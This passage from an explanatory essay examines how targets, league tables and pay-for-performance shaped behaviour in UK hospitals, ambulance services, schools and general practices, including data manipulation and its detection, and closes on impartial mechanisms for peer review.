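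One objection is that health spending may have grown faster in England than in Scotland after 1999. The estimate based on the published lists fell from 6.1 to 4.6 points when Propper and colleagues accounted for spending per person, and to 3.7 when they accounted for staff numbers instead. Both of these lower estimates were still clearly different from zero. But comparing national averages for two countries can't rule out every other change in England at the same time, so the researchers also compared English hospitals with each other.

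### How hospitals shortened their lists

A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), found that the English regime cut the average wait by 13 days relative to Scotland. It cut the 90th-percentile wait, which only a tenth of patients exceeded, by 55 days. Hospitals also admitted 11 percent more non-emergency patients.

To see how individual hospitals responded, the researchers calculated the share of patients on each hospital's waiting list who would breach the target within three months unless they came off the list. For each additional percentage point, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients over the next three months, removed about 14 more from the list without admitting them, and suspended about 8 more. Suspending patients, supposedly because they were not yet fit or available for treatment, stopped the count of their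 waiting time.

Many removals and suspensions are legitimate, because patients recover, die, go elsewhere or take a holiday. But patients don't take more holidays because their hospital is close to missing a target, so the link with pressure suggests that managers used these categories to help meet it. The data do not identify the patients, and some hospitals may have checked more carefully whether everyone on the list still needed treatment.

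There is no sign in the death rates that the targets made care worse. The death rate within 30 days of an emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 percentage points relative to Scotland, from an average of about 16 percent. But these figures cover only people admitted to hospital, so they would miss a patient who came to harm after a manager took them off the waiting list.

Critics also feared that hospitals would treat patients close to the limit ahead of more urgent cases. The University of Bristol policy brief *The success of ‘naming and shaming’* describes hospitals concentrating on the longest waits each year, to the detriment of patients who had waited much less. Propper and colleagues found only slight harm of this kind. The shortest waits rose by about a day, and they could not establish that the policy had delayed urgent cases.

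The design of the targets may have limited the gaming. Bevan and Hood compare the English regime with Soviet production targets, under which a wise factory director would exceed the plan by 5 percent but never by 25, because planners based the next target on the last result. The English government announced its targets years ahead, so a hospital's unusually good results did not make its next target harder. Because the limit on waiting times was falling, hospitals also gained less by leaving patients waiting until just before the deadline. A patient who had waited 14 months was within the limit in March 2002 but would have been over the 12-month limit that followed.

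### Response times just under eight minutes

All four UK countries also adopted the same ambulance target, which was to arrive within eight minutes at 75 percent of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. England and Wales were supposed to meet it in 2001, and Northern Ireland and Scotland several years later. Only England included it in a star rating, from 2002.

Bevan and Hamblin found that England met the target on average from 2003, while Wales and Scotland were still reaching fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time. Northern Ireland reached 51 percent in 2005–06. When Wales missed the target, its government lowered it to 65 percent and then to 60 percent, but the ambulance service missed those targets too. Lack of money does not seem to explain the Welsh failures, because the Welsh service spent more per person than rural services in England.

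Within England, effort closely followed the ratings. The table gives the number of ambulance services that met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 after that.

| Standard | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-threatening calls, 75% within 8 minutes (key target) | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| Other emergency calls, 95% within 14 or 19 minutes (minor target) | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
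| Other emergency calls, 75% within 8 minutes (no target) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last figure in the middle row covers only April to September 2004, when this standard was temporarily not a target. One would expect a drop like the one from 11 to 7 when a stake disappears, although performance had already been getting worse for two years.

Some of the improvement in the top row was fake. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the NHS's quality watchdog in England, found that staff at one service had "corrected" times of more than eight minutes to less than eight. They then examined the response times of every English service. If times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. In some services the number dropped sharply just after eight minutes, and one had a large spike at exactly eight.

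To test whether a drop was too large to be chance, the inspectors fitted a line to the calls recorded between 7:01 and 8:00 and used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00. If the line predicted 100 calls, give or take 15, and the records contained only 60, someone had probably moved about 40 calls to the other side of the limit. One service had spikes at every whole minute because staff were rounding the times, not because they were trying to meet the target.

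The inspectors concluded that about a third of the services had altered times by hand. They estimated that the alterations improved a service's result by at most 6 percent, while performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999, so most of the reported gain in speed seems to have been real. The people who changed the records did so mainly because they were under pressure to record the "right" answer. Control room staff whose own jobs are not at risk can evidently still have a stake in the results when their chief executive fears dismissal.

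Staff can manipulate which calls count, so a smooth set of response times doesn't prove that a service is honest. The share of emergency calls classed as life-threatening varied fivefold between English services. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues chose the category according to whether an ambulance could arrive in time, or changed it afterwards, but inspectors found hard evidence of this only once. In 2006, after whistle-blowers contacted the NHS's fraud investigators, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded times inaccurately. Some had started the clock late, and some had downgraded calls after the ambulance arrived late. A later audit of the Wiltshire service, which inspectors had named as one of the worst offenders about three years earlier, found that control-room staff had changed the times of nearly 600 life-threatening calls in little more than a year.

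Other tactics involved no false records. Some services allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until they were confident they could meet a separate target of dealing with emergency patients within four hours. Family doctors had to see patients within 48 hours, and Bevan and Hood report that many local health bodies responded by refusing to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. No statistical test would have found this practice, since the figures for the target were accurate. A voter raised it with the prime minister, Tony Blair, during the 2005 election campaign.

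A target can distort decisions and still do more good than harm. A study of the four-hour target, whose abstract is quoted in Club Troppo's *When big brother knows best* (2018), found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by 19 minutes and led doctors to admit more people for expensive hospital care. Deaths fell by 14 percent, and the researchers think the shorter waits were the main reason.

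For ambulances, the effect on patients is less certain. Officials had predicted that meeting the eight-minute target could save as many as 1,800 lives a year, but changing a recorded time from 8 minutes 20 seconds to 7 minutes 50 seconds saves no lives. Bevan and Hamblin recommend also recording how many patients' hearts start beating again after a cardiac arrest. If response times improved but this number didn't, someone should ask how the service had reduced its times.

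England has since replaced the eight-minute limit with an average of seven minutes, and the clock stops only when the most appropriate vehicle arrives, according to Nuffield Trust's *Ambulance response times*. An average removes the particular incentive to record 8:01 as 7:59, though a service could still benefit from recording every response as a few seconds faster. Services have consistently missed the response-time targets since early 2021. The Government Analysis Function's *Summary of ambulance response time data in the UK* explains that the four nations now use different categories, standards and rules for starting and stopping the clock, so repeating the comparison between countries would be difficult today.

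### Publication as a stake

English managers had no bonus formula, but their careers and reputations gave them a strong indirect stake in their results. In the small model, the English regime raised b, the manager's stake, without changing pay, and both honest effort and manipulation rose, as the model predicts. Under the Scottish and Welsh regimes, b was lower but not zero.

It is harder to say how much of the effect came from publication and how much from the threat of dismissal. England introduced tougher targets, sanctions and closer attention to individual hospitals at the same time, and Propper and colleagues say they cannot separate their effects. Bevan and Hamblin think damage to reputations was crucial, but call for more research on how much the threat to jobs contributed.

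An American experiment by Judith Hibbard and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of publication. A report ranked 24 hospitals in Wisconsin on deaths and complications. The public could read about one group of hospitals in a newspaper insert, in libraries and online. Managers of a second group received their results privately, and a third group received no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than either of the other groups. Their managers did not expect to lose patients, and market shares hardly changed. Managers of the poorly ranked hospitals acted because they were worried about their hospitals' reputations.

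Publishing figures is not enough if nobody reads them. From 1984, Scotland published hospital death and readmission rates in reports that were explicitly not meant as league tables. Evaluations found that hospital staff rarely used them. New York's reports on heart surgery, by contrast, identified hospitals with unusually high death rates, and mainly those hospitals used the data to improve. The New York reports also gave surgeons a reason to turn away the sickest patients.

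Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measure nobody has reason to game is unlikely to be taken seriously, so governments should keep up the pressure and design the system to catch gaming. This is persuasive for failing ambulance services, but applying it to everyone would underestimate intrinsic motivation. Even the Welsh service, with little to fear from its results, reached more than half of the most urgent calls within eight minutes.

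### Welsh schools without league tables

Wales provides evidence on what happens when a government stops publishing school results. From 1992, the governments of England and Wales published every secondary school's exam results. Newspapers turned them into league tables, which usually ranked schools by the percentage of pupils who got at least five good grades (A* to C) in their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. In July 2001 the Welsh government announced that it would stop publishing the tables. It wanted an alternative to England's more market-minded approach and argued that neither teachers nor the public supported the tables.

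Little else about the system changed. Welsh pupils took the same kind of exams, which mattered as much as ever for their futures. Inspections continued, and local authorities still received each school's results and used them to challenge the school. Many schools also published their own results. In Cardiff, 12 out of 17 did, and the five that didn't had significantly lower scores than the local average. Without the official public comparison, schools had a smaller stake in their results, but they still had one.

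Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2010), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, matched each Welsh school with a similar English one. They compared pupils who took their GCSEs in 2000 and 2001 with pupils who chose their courses after the announcement and took their GCSEs between 2004 and 2008. They controlled for pupils' test results at 14, so the estimates concern progress over the last two years of compulsory school.

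Results rose faster in England than in Wales. Welsh schools fell behind similar English schools by 1.92 GCSE grades per pupil, roughly one grade in each of two subjects, and by 3.4 percentage points in the share of pupils with at least five good grades. Burgess and colleagues compare the effect with optimistic estimates of the gain from making classes about 30 percent smaller.

Schools in the top quarter of the league tables showed no effect from their abolition. The losses were largest in schools with the poorest pupils and those with the weakest earlier results. Pupils in the worst-performing quarter of schools lost about three grades, according to Tes' *Abolishing league tables impacts results*. A school near the top probably risked little embarrassment, so it had less to lose by relaxing, and its staff may have had other reasons to work hard.

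Burgess and colleagues did not find larger losses where several schools competed for the same pupils. Larger losses would be expected there if the effect came mainly from parents no longer being able to use league tables to avoid bad schools, which is partly how the tables are supposed to work. Burgess and colleagues also found no clear change in how pupils of different abilities or backgrounds were spread across schools. As in Wisconsin, reputation may have mattered more than the loss of customers.

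### Learning or exam technique

A fall in exam results could mean that pupils learned less, or that teachers spent less time on tactics. When schools are measured by how many pupils get five good grades (C or above), one common tactic is to concentrate on pupils who are likely to get a D but might get a C. Raising a D to a C may improve the school's position, whereas raising a B to an A does not.

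To test whether schools had mainly been gaming the ranked figure, Burgess and colleagues also looked at pupils' average points across all their GCSEs, which the league tables did not rank. If schools had, the ranked figure should have fallen much more than the average. The two fell by almost the same amount, 0.24 and 0.23 of a standard deviation between schools, so the lost progress did not come only from schools paying less attention to pupils on the borderline.

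This check can't detect coaching that raises every grade. Both figures come from the same exams, and a school that practised old papers in all subjects would improve both. To separate coaching from learning, the researchers would have needed a second test with no consequences for schools, like those in Texas and Kenya. They also acknowledge that teachers without league tables might have turned to broader aims that exams don't measure. The data therefore show that publication led schools to produce better exam results across the board, but they don't show how much more pupils knew.

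Small differences in the value of vocational qualifications that counted as GCSEs could also have affected the comparison. England introduced new versions of these qualifications in 2005 and Wales in 2007. But in England in 2006 they made up only 4.3 percent of a typical pupil's points, and 9.5 percent among the tenth of pupils with the weakest earlier results. Burgess and colleagues think this is too little to explain their findings.

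Welsh schools generally had less money and poorer pupils than English ones, so the researchers matched schools on both and allowed for changes in spending and poverty over time. They also checked whether families had moved to private schools or across the border, and found no large change in either. England introduced a daily literacy lesson in primary schools in 1998, which could have helped the later English pupils. But any lasting benefit should already have appeared in their results at 14, which the comparison takes into account.

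Devolution itself could have harmed Welsh schools in ways unrelated to league tables. Primary schools offer a check, because Wales had never published tables for them. Over the same period, Welsh primary schools improved relative to English ones, so there was no general decline. This evidence is limited, however, because Wales stopped using external exams for primary pupils in 2005 and relied on teachers' assessments, which may not be comparable with those in England.

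Wales reversed its policy on school tables in 2011. The University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice* says publicity about the study, which the university's own researchers carried out, contributed to the decision.

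## Family doctors after their quality payments ended

British family doctors have lost a financial stake in performance measures, whereas the stake Welsh schools lost when league tables ended came from publicity. Patients in the UK register with a general practice, typically a small business that its doctors own and the NHS pays. In April 2004 all four UK countries introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF), which paid practices for their results on about 150 indicators. It initially provided 20 to 25 percent of practices' income, according to *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer and colleagues, 2025). The NHS stopped paying for some indicators in 2006, 2011 and 2014, and Scotland left the scheme altogether in 2016. Practices kept computer records throughout, so researchers could track the recorded results after payment ended.

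### How a practice could raise its score

Many of the clinical indicators were ratios. One was the share of patients with coronary heart disease whose last blood pressure reading was no higher than 150/90. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2008), in *Doctor behaviour under a pay for performance contract*, set out how the scheme calculated these scores:

score = patients who met the standard / (patients on the disease register − patients excluded).

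A practice earned nothing for a score of 25 percent or less. Above that, the payment rose linearly with the score up to an upper threshold, which was 70 percent for this indicator. Scores above the threshold earned no extra money.

Suppose a practice has 200 patients with heart disease and has controlled the blood pressure of 120 of them, a score of 60 percent. It can reach the 70 percent threshold either by controlling the blood pressure of 20 more patients or by excluding 29 who missed the target, because 120 is just over 70 percent of 171. Either way, an average practice would have earned about £530 more in 2005–06.

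A practice could also raise its score by entering readings that staff had previously left out of the coded part of the record, because a patient with no recorded reading counted as a failure. Staff could be selective about which readings they entered. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the blood pressure readings that counted towards payment were at the payment target and were systematically lower than those from other times of the year.

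Doctors could exclude patients who were terminally ill, were allergic to the medicine, were already on the highest dose they could tolerate or had ignored three invitations to attend. Without this rule, practices would have had a reason to press treatment on people it might harm. But the practices themselves decided whom to exclude. *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that patients who were older, poorer or had several illnesses were slightly more likely to be excluded, and that excluded patients were more likely to die in the following year. One would expect this if doctors were mostly excluding people too ill to benefit, but it also means that any improper exclusions could fall on vulnerable patients.

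Gravelle and colleagues used the upper threshold to look for improper exclusions. A practice below it could earn more by excluding patients, while a practice above it could not. Comparing the two groups in the same year would be misleading, because exclusions themselves can lift a practice over the threshold. The researchers therefore sorted 916 Scottish practices by their results in the scheme's first year and compared their exclusions in the second. Where practices had been below the threshold, they excluded 8.55 percent of patients. Gravelle and colleagues estimate that without the incentive they would have excluded 7.25 percent, which makes about one exclusion in seven improper. (The paper's abstract gives a lower estimate, of 0.87 percent of patients instead of 1.3.)

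Practices that missed the threshold may have had more patients with good reasons for exclusion. To allow for this, the researchers also compared different indicators within the same practice. The effect was then about half as large, but still clearly different from zero. In the published version of the study, *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (2010), Gravelle, Sutton and Ma conclude that practices "acted on denominators as well as numerators".

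Most practices did more than the scheme paid for. In the second year they were above the upper threshold in 92 percent of cases, and in those cases they could have treated 11.8 percent fewer patients without losing any money. Gravelle and colleagues interpret this as partial altruism, which is intrinsic motivation in the small model. The extra treatment may have been partly due to caution, since a practice can't predict its final score exactly, or to the scores being public.

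### Checks that were still partly paid for

Kontopantelis, Springate and colleagues (2014), in *Withdrawing performance indicators*, studied eight indicators that the scheme had dropped. The central payment system no longer tracked these indicators, so the researchers reconstructed the results from patients' records at 644 practices. Because they kept excluded patients in the count, a change in exclusions could not affect the results.

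Two of the payments had ended in 2006. One was for giving flu jabs to patients with asthma, and the other was for checking the blood of patients who took lithium, a psychiatric drug. The other six ended in 2011 and were for measuring blood pressure, cholesterol or blood sugar in patients with heart disease, diabetes or stroke. Practices were already doing these checks for about nine patients in ten, so the payments could do little more to raise that rate.

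Performance hardly changed after the payments ended. For five of the six payments that ended in 2011, the researchers found no clear effect in the following year. Cholesterol checks for heart patients fell 1.2 percentage points below the expected level, so about 21,500 fewer patients were checked nationally than expected. Lithium checks rose slightly, from 91.1 percent in the last paid year to 92.5 percent six years later.

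However, the doctors still had a stake in most of these checks. A practice no longer earned anything for measuring a diabetic patient's blood pressure, but it still earned money for controlling it, and a patient without a reading counted as uncontrolled. Practices also still earned money for keeping patients' lithium levels within the safe range, but the most an average practice could earn from lithium patients fell from £1,018 to £255 a year, and the score it needed to earn the full amount rose from 70 to 90 percent. Doctors kept checking anyway, probably because too much lithium is dangerous.

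The flu jab is the best test of the eight, because about two-thirds of the asthma patients were not covered by any other payment for flu jabs. The vaccination rate stayed between 78 and 79 percent, and the researchers estimated a fall of only 0.7 percentage points after adjusting for changes in the practices, even though new evidence had cast doubt on whether the jab helped people with asthma. Practices were still vaccinating many other patients, so including those with asthma may have taken little extra work. *Multitasking two part contracts and bunching an application to doctors tasks* (2025), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, found that some of the tasks UK family doctors do for chronic diseases are complements, which means that doing one makes another easier or more worthwhile. Paying for one of these tasks can therefore help to sustain another that is unpaid.

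### Twelve payments that ended in 2014

A later, larger round of removals had very different results. In *Quality of Care in the United Kingdom after Removal of Financial Incentives*, Minchin, Roland and colleagues (2018) followed 12 indicators that lost their payments in 2014, using records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients. In the first year, performance on all 12 fell relative to the earlier trend. Performance changed little on six indicators that the scheme still paid for, so a general decline in family medicine can't explain the falls.

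The largest fall was in recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure, which dropped by 62.3 percentage points. Thyroid tests for patients with an underactive thyroid fell by 12.1 points, and the share of heart patients with controlled cholesterol fell by 10.7 points. The smallest fall was 5.8 points, for recording whether adults smoked, according to Pulse's *GP quality of care declined after QOF incentives were removed, study claims*. After three years, the fall in recorded lifestyle advice had grown to 71.6 points.

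The two studies probably differ mainly because practices in the earlier one were still earning money from related indicators. The closest comparison is cholesterol in heart patients. In 2011 the scheme stopped paying for the test but still paid for control, and testing fell by 1.2 points. In 2014 it stopped paying for control too, and recorded control fell by 10.7 points. An untested patient counts as uncontrolled, so a drop in testing could have produced much of that fall. For stroke patients, the scheme stopped paying for cholesterol testing and control at the same time. Recording of smoking status, which fell least, also still helped practices earn money, because the scheme went on paying them to advise smokers with chronic conditions to quit.

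The indicators also differed. Most of those in the earlier study were routine measurements, whereas those removed in 2014 included three kinds of advice that practices had not systematically recorded before the scheme. The falls after the 2014 removals were immediate, so a longer follow-up doesn't explain the difference in results.

In *Assessing the uptake of incentivised physical health checks*, Matias, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) studied patients with serious mental illness, who are at greater risk of physical disease and should have a yearly health check. When payment for recording their body mass index ended in 2014, the share with a recorded check fell from 66 to 50 percent in a year. When payment returned in 2019, the share rose from 48 to 57 percent. Payment for recording alcohol use ended in 2019, and the share with a recorded check fell from 54 to 41 percent. Practices were paid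 for checking these patients' blood pressure throughout, and compared with those checks, the return of payment raised body mass checks by 10.2 percentage points. The timing makes it unlikely that something other than money caused all these changes.

### Less care or less recording

Payment clearly affected the recorded numbers. What patients lost is harder to establish, because a recorded rate has several parts:

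recorded rate = (care given × share of it that staff record) + entries without real care.

When the recorded rate falls after a payment ends, the fall alone doesn't show whether patients are receiving much less care or staff are recording less of it. Suppose 80 percent of patients receive advice about their diet, and staff record 95 percent of those conversations. Another 4 percent of patients have a ticked box but had no conversation, so the recorded rate is 76 + 4 = 80 percent. A year after the payment ends, the rate is 60 percent. If the false entries have stopped and staff still record 95 percent of conversations, about 63 percent of patients now receive advice. If the false entries have stopped but staff now record only three-quarters of conversations, doctors still advise 80 percent of patients.

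Laboratory tests are easier to interpret because blood test results enter the patient's record automatically. Staff can't easily forget to record a test, and they can't tick a box for one that never took place. The recorded rate is therefore close to the actual rate of testing, and the 12-point fall in thyroid testing means that fewer patients had the test. Minchin and colleagues conclude the same, though they attribute part of the overall decline to changes in record-keeping.

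Some of the other falls probably had little to do with care. One of the 12 indicators was the share of epilepsy patients recorded as free of seizures. Andrew Green of the British Medical Association, the doctors' union, pointed out to Pulse that patients do not have more convulsions because a doctor has stopped recording them. The fall in lifestyle advice is more ambiguous. It seems unlikely that real conversations fell by 62 points within a year, or that every ticked box had stood for a useful conversation.

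Green also argued that many of the yearly tests, such as cholesterol tests for diabetic patients already well controlled on treatment, had never been necessary. If so, even a real fall in testing may be no loss. Ordering a blood test only to raise the score is manipulation, even if the result is genuine. Laboratory records can show that doctors ordered fewer tests, but not whether the missing tests were worth doing.

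Three years after the payments ended, thyroid testing was 9.2 percentage points below its earlier trend, and blood sugar testing in people with serious mental illness was 37.5 points below. These patients die about 20 years earlier than average, mostly from preventable causes, so it is hard to dismiss all of the missing tests as unnecessary.

### Scotland and England after 2016

Indicators that lose their payments are usually ones that officials consider less important or unlikely to improve further. Scotland avoided this selection problem when it left the scheme in April 2016, because it ended the payments for every indicator at once. The Scottish government wanted to reduce paperwork and give doctors more time with patients. It kept collecting some of the data for three years, while England continued to pay.

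*Estimated impact from the withdrawal of primary care financial incentives* (Morales, Minchin and colleagues, 2023) compared Scotland with England on 16 indicators. Scotland's recorded performance fell significantly relative to England's on 12 of them in the first year, and was still significantly lower on 10 after three years. The table groups the indicators by what they measured.

| Indicator | How the information usually enters the record | Change relative to England after three years |
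|---|---|---|
| Care plan for serious mental illness | Staff tick a box | −40.2 points |
| Foot examination for diabetes | Staff tick a box | −22.8 points |
| Blood pressure control (six indicators) | Staff choose whether to enter a coded reading | −10.4 to −18.5 points |
| Blood sugar control in diabetes (three indicators) | Laboratory result arrives automatically | −2.1 to −5.0 points |
| Drugs to prevent blood clots in heart disease | Prescriptions are mostly electronic | −1.4 points |

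The other four indicators, all for flu jabs, fell by 2.4 to 3.9 points. These falls could have been due to chance, as could the change for clot-preventing drugs and the smallest change for blood sugar.

The falls were largest where staff had the most control over the record. Morales and colleagues think some of the decline probably reflects less documentation, and are uncertain how much care was lost where staff only ticked a box. They conclude, mainly from the measures of blood sugar and treatment, where record-keeping matters least, that ending the payments probably had small negative effects on care itself.

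The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the pattern. Writing a care plan or examining a patient's feet takes much longer than ordering a blood test, so a busy practice might drop those tasks first. Blood pressure helps to separate the two explanations because it is quick to measure. Among patients with diabetes, recorded control of blood pressure fell by 10.4 points on the looser of two targets, while control of blood sugar fell by at most 5. Practices seem unlikely to have kept testing these patients' blood but stopped measuring their blood pressure. More plausibly, staff took less trouble to enter readings in the part of the record that had counted towards payment, or stopped selecting the readings that met the target.

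The Scottish results also differ from those of the 2014 removals in England, where tests fell by more than 10 points. Doctors would presumably monitor blood sugar without being paid to, because it is central to treating diabetes, but they may have seen less value in a yearly thyroid test for a patient who felt well. The model treats intrinsic motivation t as a single number, but doctors seem to have much more of it for some tasks than for others.

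### Exclusions when the payment stops

Morales and colleagues counted all patients to whom an indicator applied, including those whom practices had judged unsuitable, so the falls in Scotland can't have come from a change in such exclusions. This makes the results easier to interpret, but it also hides whether practices stopped excluding patients to improve their scores, a kind of gaming that should end when the payment does.

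*Opting out of the Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF)* (Tzortziou Brown, Hayre and Ford, 2024) describes how local health officials in Tower Hamlets, a poor part of east London, let practices leave the scheme without losing money. Of the 36 practices, 29 left and joined a local scheme that paid for 33 of the 77 national indicators and placed more weight on caring for the whole person.

Exclusion rates fell on 10 of 16 indicators at the practices that left and rose on 13 of 16 at those that stayed, although the rises could have been due to chance. Exclusions can matter a lot, as the results show for one indicator, a review with each patient soon after a cancer diagnosis. The local scheme monitored these reviews but did not pay for them.

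| Cancer reviews | Left, before | Left, after | Stayed, before | Stayed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score without excluded patients | 96% | 80% | 95% | 97% |
| Score counting all patients | 83% | 63% | 78% | 62% |
| Patients excluded | 14% | 22% | 18% | 35% |

On the scheme's own scores, the practices that left did much worse and those that stayed did slightly better. But the practices that stayed kept their score high by excluding about a third of their patients. When all patients are counted, both groups reviewed far fewer than before and ended up at almost the same level.

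The data don't record the reasons for these exclusions, so they may have been legitimate. Exclusions for this indicator also rose at the practices that left, against the general pattern. One group had only seven practices, which had chosen to stay, so the comparison can't show what the payments caused. But anyone who judged the change by the official score alone would have greatly overestimated what patients lost when practices left.

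### Comparing the gains with the losses

In the small model, introducing a stake raises effort by as much as removing it lowers effort. Ho and colleagues tested a similar claim by combining results from studies of the scheme's introduction and withdrawal. They compared each indicator with its earlier trend and reported the median difference, in percentage points.

| | After one year | After three years |
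|---|---|---|
| Payment introduced, all indicators | +6.1 | +0.7 |
| Payment withdrawn, all indicators | −10.7 | −12.8 |
| Payment introduced, matched indicators | +3.8 | +1.4 |
| Payment withdrawn, matched indicators | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| Never paid for, after the scheme began | 0.0 | −1.9 |

The first two rows cover different indicators. The indicators with known results after withdrawal include some kinds of advice that practices had hardly ever recorded before the scheme, so nobody could measure the gain when payment began. The matched rows give a fairer comparison because they use 14 groups of the same or similar indicators. In those rows, the gain and the loss were almost identical after one year, as the model predicts, but the loss was larger after three years.

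One possible reason is that payment weakened doctors' own motivation, so that they did less afterwards than if they had never been paid. Ho and colleagues mention this possibility, but the figures don't establish it. Care was already improving before 2004 because of new guidelines and other programmes, and the estimates assume that it would have kept improving at the same rate. For example, an indicator might start at 70 percent and be rising by 2 points a year. If it reaches 77.4 percent after three years of payment, it is 1.4 points above the trend and 7.4 points above where it started. If it then loses 3.9 points when payment ends, it falls to 73.5 percent. The loss is larger than the estimated gain, but patients are still more likely to receive the care than before the scheme.

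Improvements also faded after payment ended in two randomised trials cited by Ho and colleagues, one on treating high blood pressure in the United States and one on chlamydia testing in Australia. Morales and colleagues note three studies in which quality did not decline, but in all three the payments had been part of a broader programme to improve care, which may have changed how the practices worked.

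The last row of the table suggests that the payments had drawn some attention away from other work. Three years after the scheme began, care it had never paid for was slightly worse than the earlier trend predicted. If Scottish doctors turned back to that work after 2016, patients may have gained something to offset the missing care plans. Nobody knows whether they did, because the Scottish data covered only indicators the scheme had paid for.

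Better evidence would have to come from data that practices have no reason to adjust or stop recording. Morales and colleagues suggest comparing blood pressure readings with prescriptions for blood pressure drugs and hospital admissions for heart attacks. If recorded control fell but prescriptions and heart attacks did not change, most of the decline was probably in recording rather than care. In an interview, *What Happens When Pay for Performance Incentives Are Withdrawn?*, Bruce Guthrie, who worked on the English, Scottish and review studies, proposed a similar check for contraception. Recorded advice about long-acting methods dropped sharply after 2014, and prescriptions would show whether women were using them less.

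Guthrie also suggested that health services choose at random which practices lose a payment first. England could still do this. Its scheme has changed over time but keeps its core design, according to the 2025 study *How does the quality of outcomes framework impact*.

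## Peer reviewers who cannot affect their own chances

The family doctors had a stake because the NHS paid them for their results, and the NHS could remove that stake by ending the payments. Applicants for a grant or a prize who judge one another have a stake even though nobody pays them for their marks, because a low mark for a rival improves their own chances. An organiser can remove this stake without changing the prize, by choosing the winners so that no applicant's marks affect whether that applicant wins.

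Funders ask applicants to judge one another because often few others are qualified to do it. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) normally convenes panels of experts and excludes anyone with a conflict of interest. As more researchers in a field apply, the NSF has more proposals to review and fewer eligible experts to review them.

### Marking down a rival

*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms*, a survey by Olckers and Walsh (2022), illustrates the temptation with an example, adapted here, in which three people compete for one prize. The person with the most nominations wins, and a coin toss settles ties. Anna nominates Ben and Carla, and Ben nominates Carla. Carla thinks Ben deserves the prize, but if she nominates him, they tie with two nominations each and she has a 50% chance of winning, whereas she is certain to win if she nominates nobody.

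People do act on this temptation. *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game* (Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing, 2016) reported a laboratory experiment in which participants created images and submitted them to exhibitions. According to Balietti's article in The Conversation, *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair*, each of the 144 participants anonymously rated three other people's images from 0 to 10 in every round. Highly rated images went on display and earned money for their creators. In one condition, each displayed image earned a fixed amount. In the other, the successful creators shared the reward, so reviewers lost money when somebody else succeeded.

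When participants had to share the reward, a number of reviewers deliberately gave low scores to people who had chosen the same exhibition as they had. Reviewers also agreed with each other less. Some of that disagreement may have arisen because the images became more varied under competition, and so perhaps harder to judge, but this wouldn't explain why direct competitors got lower scores.

The researchers also asked 620 people outside the experiment to rate the images. Across 23,627 ratings, these people did not rate the images made under competition as significantly more creative. Reviewers rejected more images under competition, but the average quality of the displayed images did not improve, because the reviewers also rejected more good ones. Balietti told Times Higher Education that the most likely reason was that reviewers were marking down their rivals.

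Olckers and Walsh cite a study in which employees competing for promotion gave their co-workers lower grades, so this behaviour is not limited to laboratory experiments with prizes of a few francs.

### Choosing winners impartially

A selection rule is *impartial* if no applicant's report changes that applicant's own probability of winning. If Carla changes her report and all the other reports stay the same, her chance of winning doesn't change. Other applicants' chances may change, since otherwise there would be no reason to ask for her report.

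In 2008, the economists de Clippel, Moulin and Tideman studied impartial decisions for groups dividing something that could be split into shares. Alon and colleagues (2011) and Holzman and Moulin (2013) then independently applied the idea to choosing winners, where an applicant either gets the prize or doesn't.

Impartiality is hard to achieve without some randomness. Suppose that Anna and Ben are the only candidates, each nominates the other, and the rule gives the prize to Anna. If Ben withdraws his nomination, an impartial rule must leave his own chance at zero, so Anna still wins, even though she now has no nominations and Ben has one. Alon and colleagues, and Holzman and Moulin, showed that in larger groups too, any impartial rule that always picks one winner without using chance must sometimes choose someone with no nominations, or someone with a single nomination over someone whom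 everybody else nominated.

The *partition mechanism* divides the applicants into groups at random. Suppose six applicants, A to F in order of merit, compete for two grants. The funder divides them into two groups of three. Each applicant marks only the people in the other group, and the person with the highest total in each group gets a grant. The table shows one possible result, with marks out of 10.

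| Applicant | Group | Marks from the other group | Total | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9, 10, 8 | 27 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 8, 9, 8 | 25 | No |
| E | 1 | 5, 6, 5 | 16 | No |
| C | 2 | 8, 7, 8 | 23 | Yes |
| D | 2 | 7, 6, 7 | 20 | No |
| F | 2 | 4, 3, 5 | 12 | No |

B cannot gain by marking anyone down, because B's rivals for the first group's grant are A and E, and B doesn't mark either of them. But B had the second-highest total and lost to C because the two best applicants landed in the same group. Two of the other five applicants join A's group, so the chance that B is in it is 2/5. If everyone marks accurately, A always wins a grant, and the second grant goes to B 60 percent of the time, to C 30 percent and to D 10 percent.

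The loss is proportionately smaller in larger competitions. If 40 applicants compete for ten grants and each group of 20 gets five, on average about one of the ten best applicants misses out.

Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, reduce the loss by giving more places to stronger groups. Each applicant divides one point among people in other groups, and each group's share of the places equals its share of all the points. Applicants still can't improve their own chances, because each gives away exactly one point, none of it to their own group. In one example, eight applicants form four pairs and compete for five places. Equal shares would be 1.25 places per pair, but based on the marks, the strongest pair's share is 1.55 and the weakest pair's is 1.02. A lottery then rounds the shares to whole numbers, with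 the odds set so that each pair receives its exact share on average. The method needs at least three groups. With two, all of each group's points go to the other, so the shares never change.

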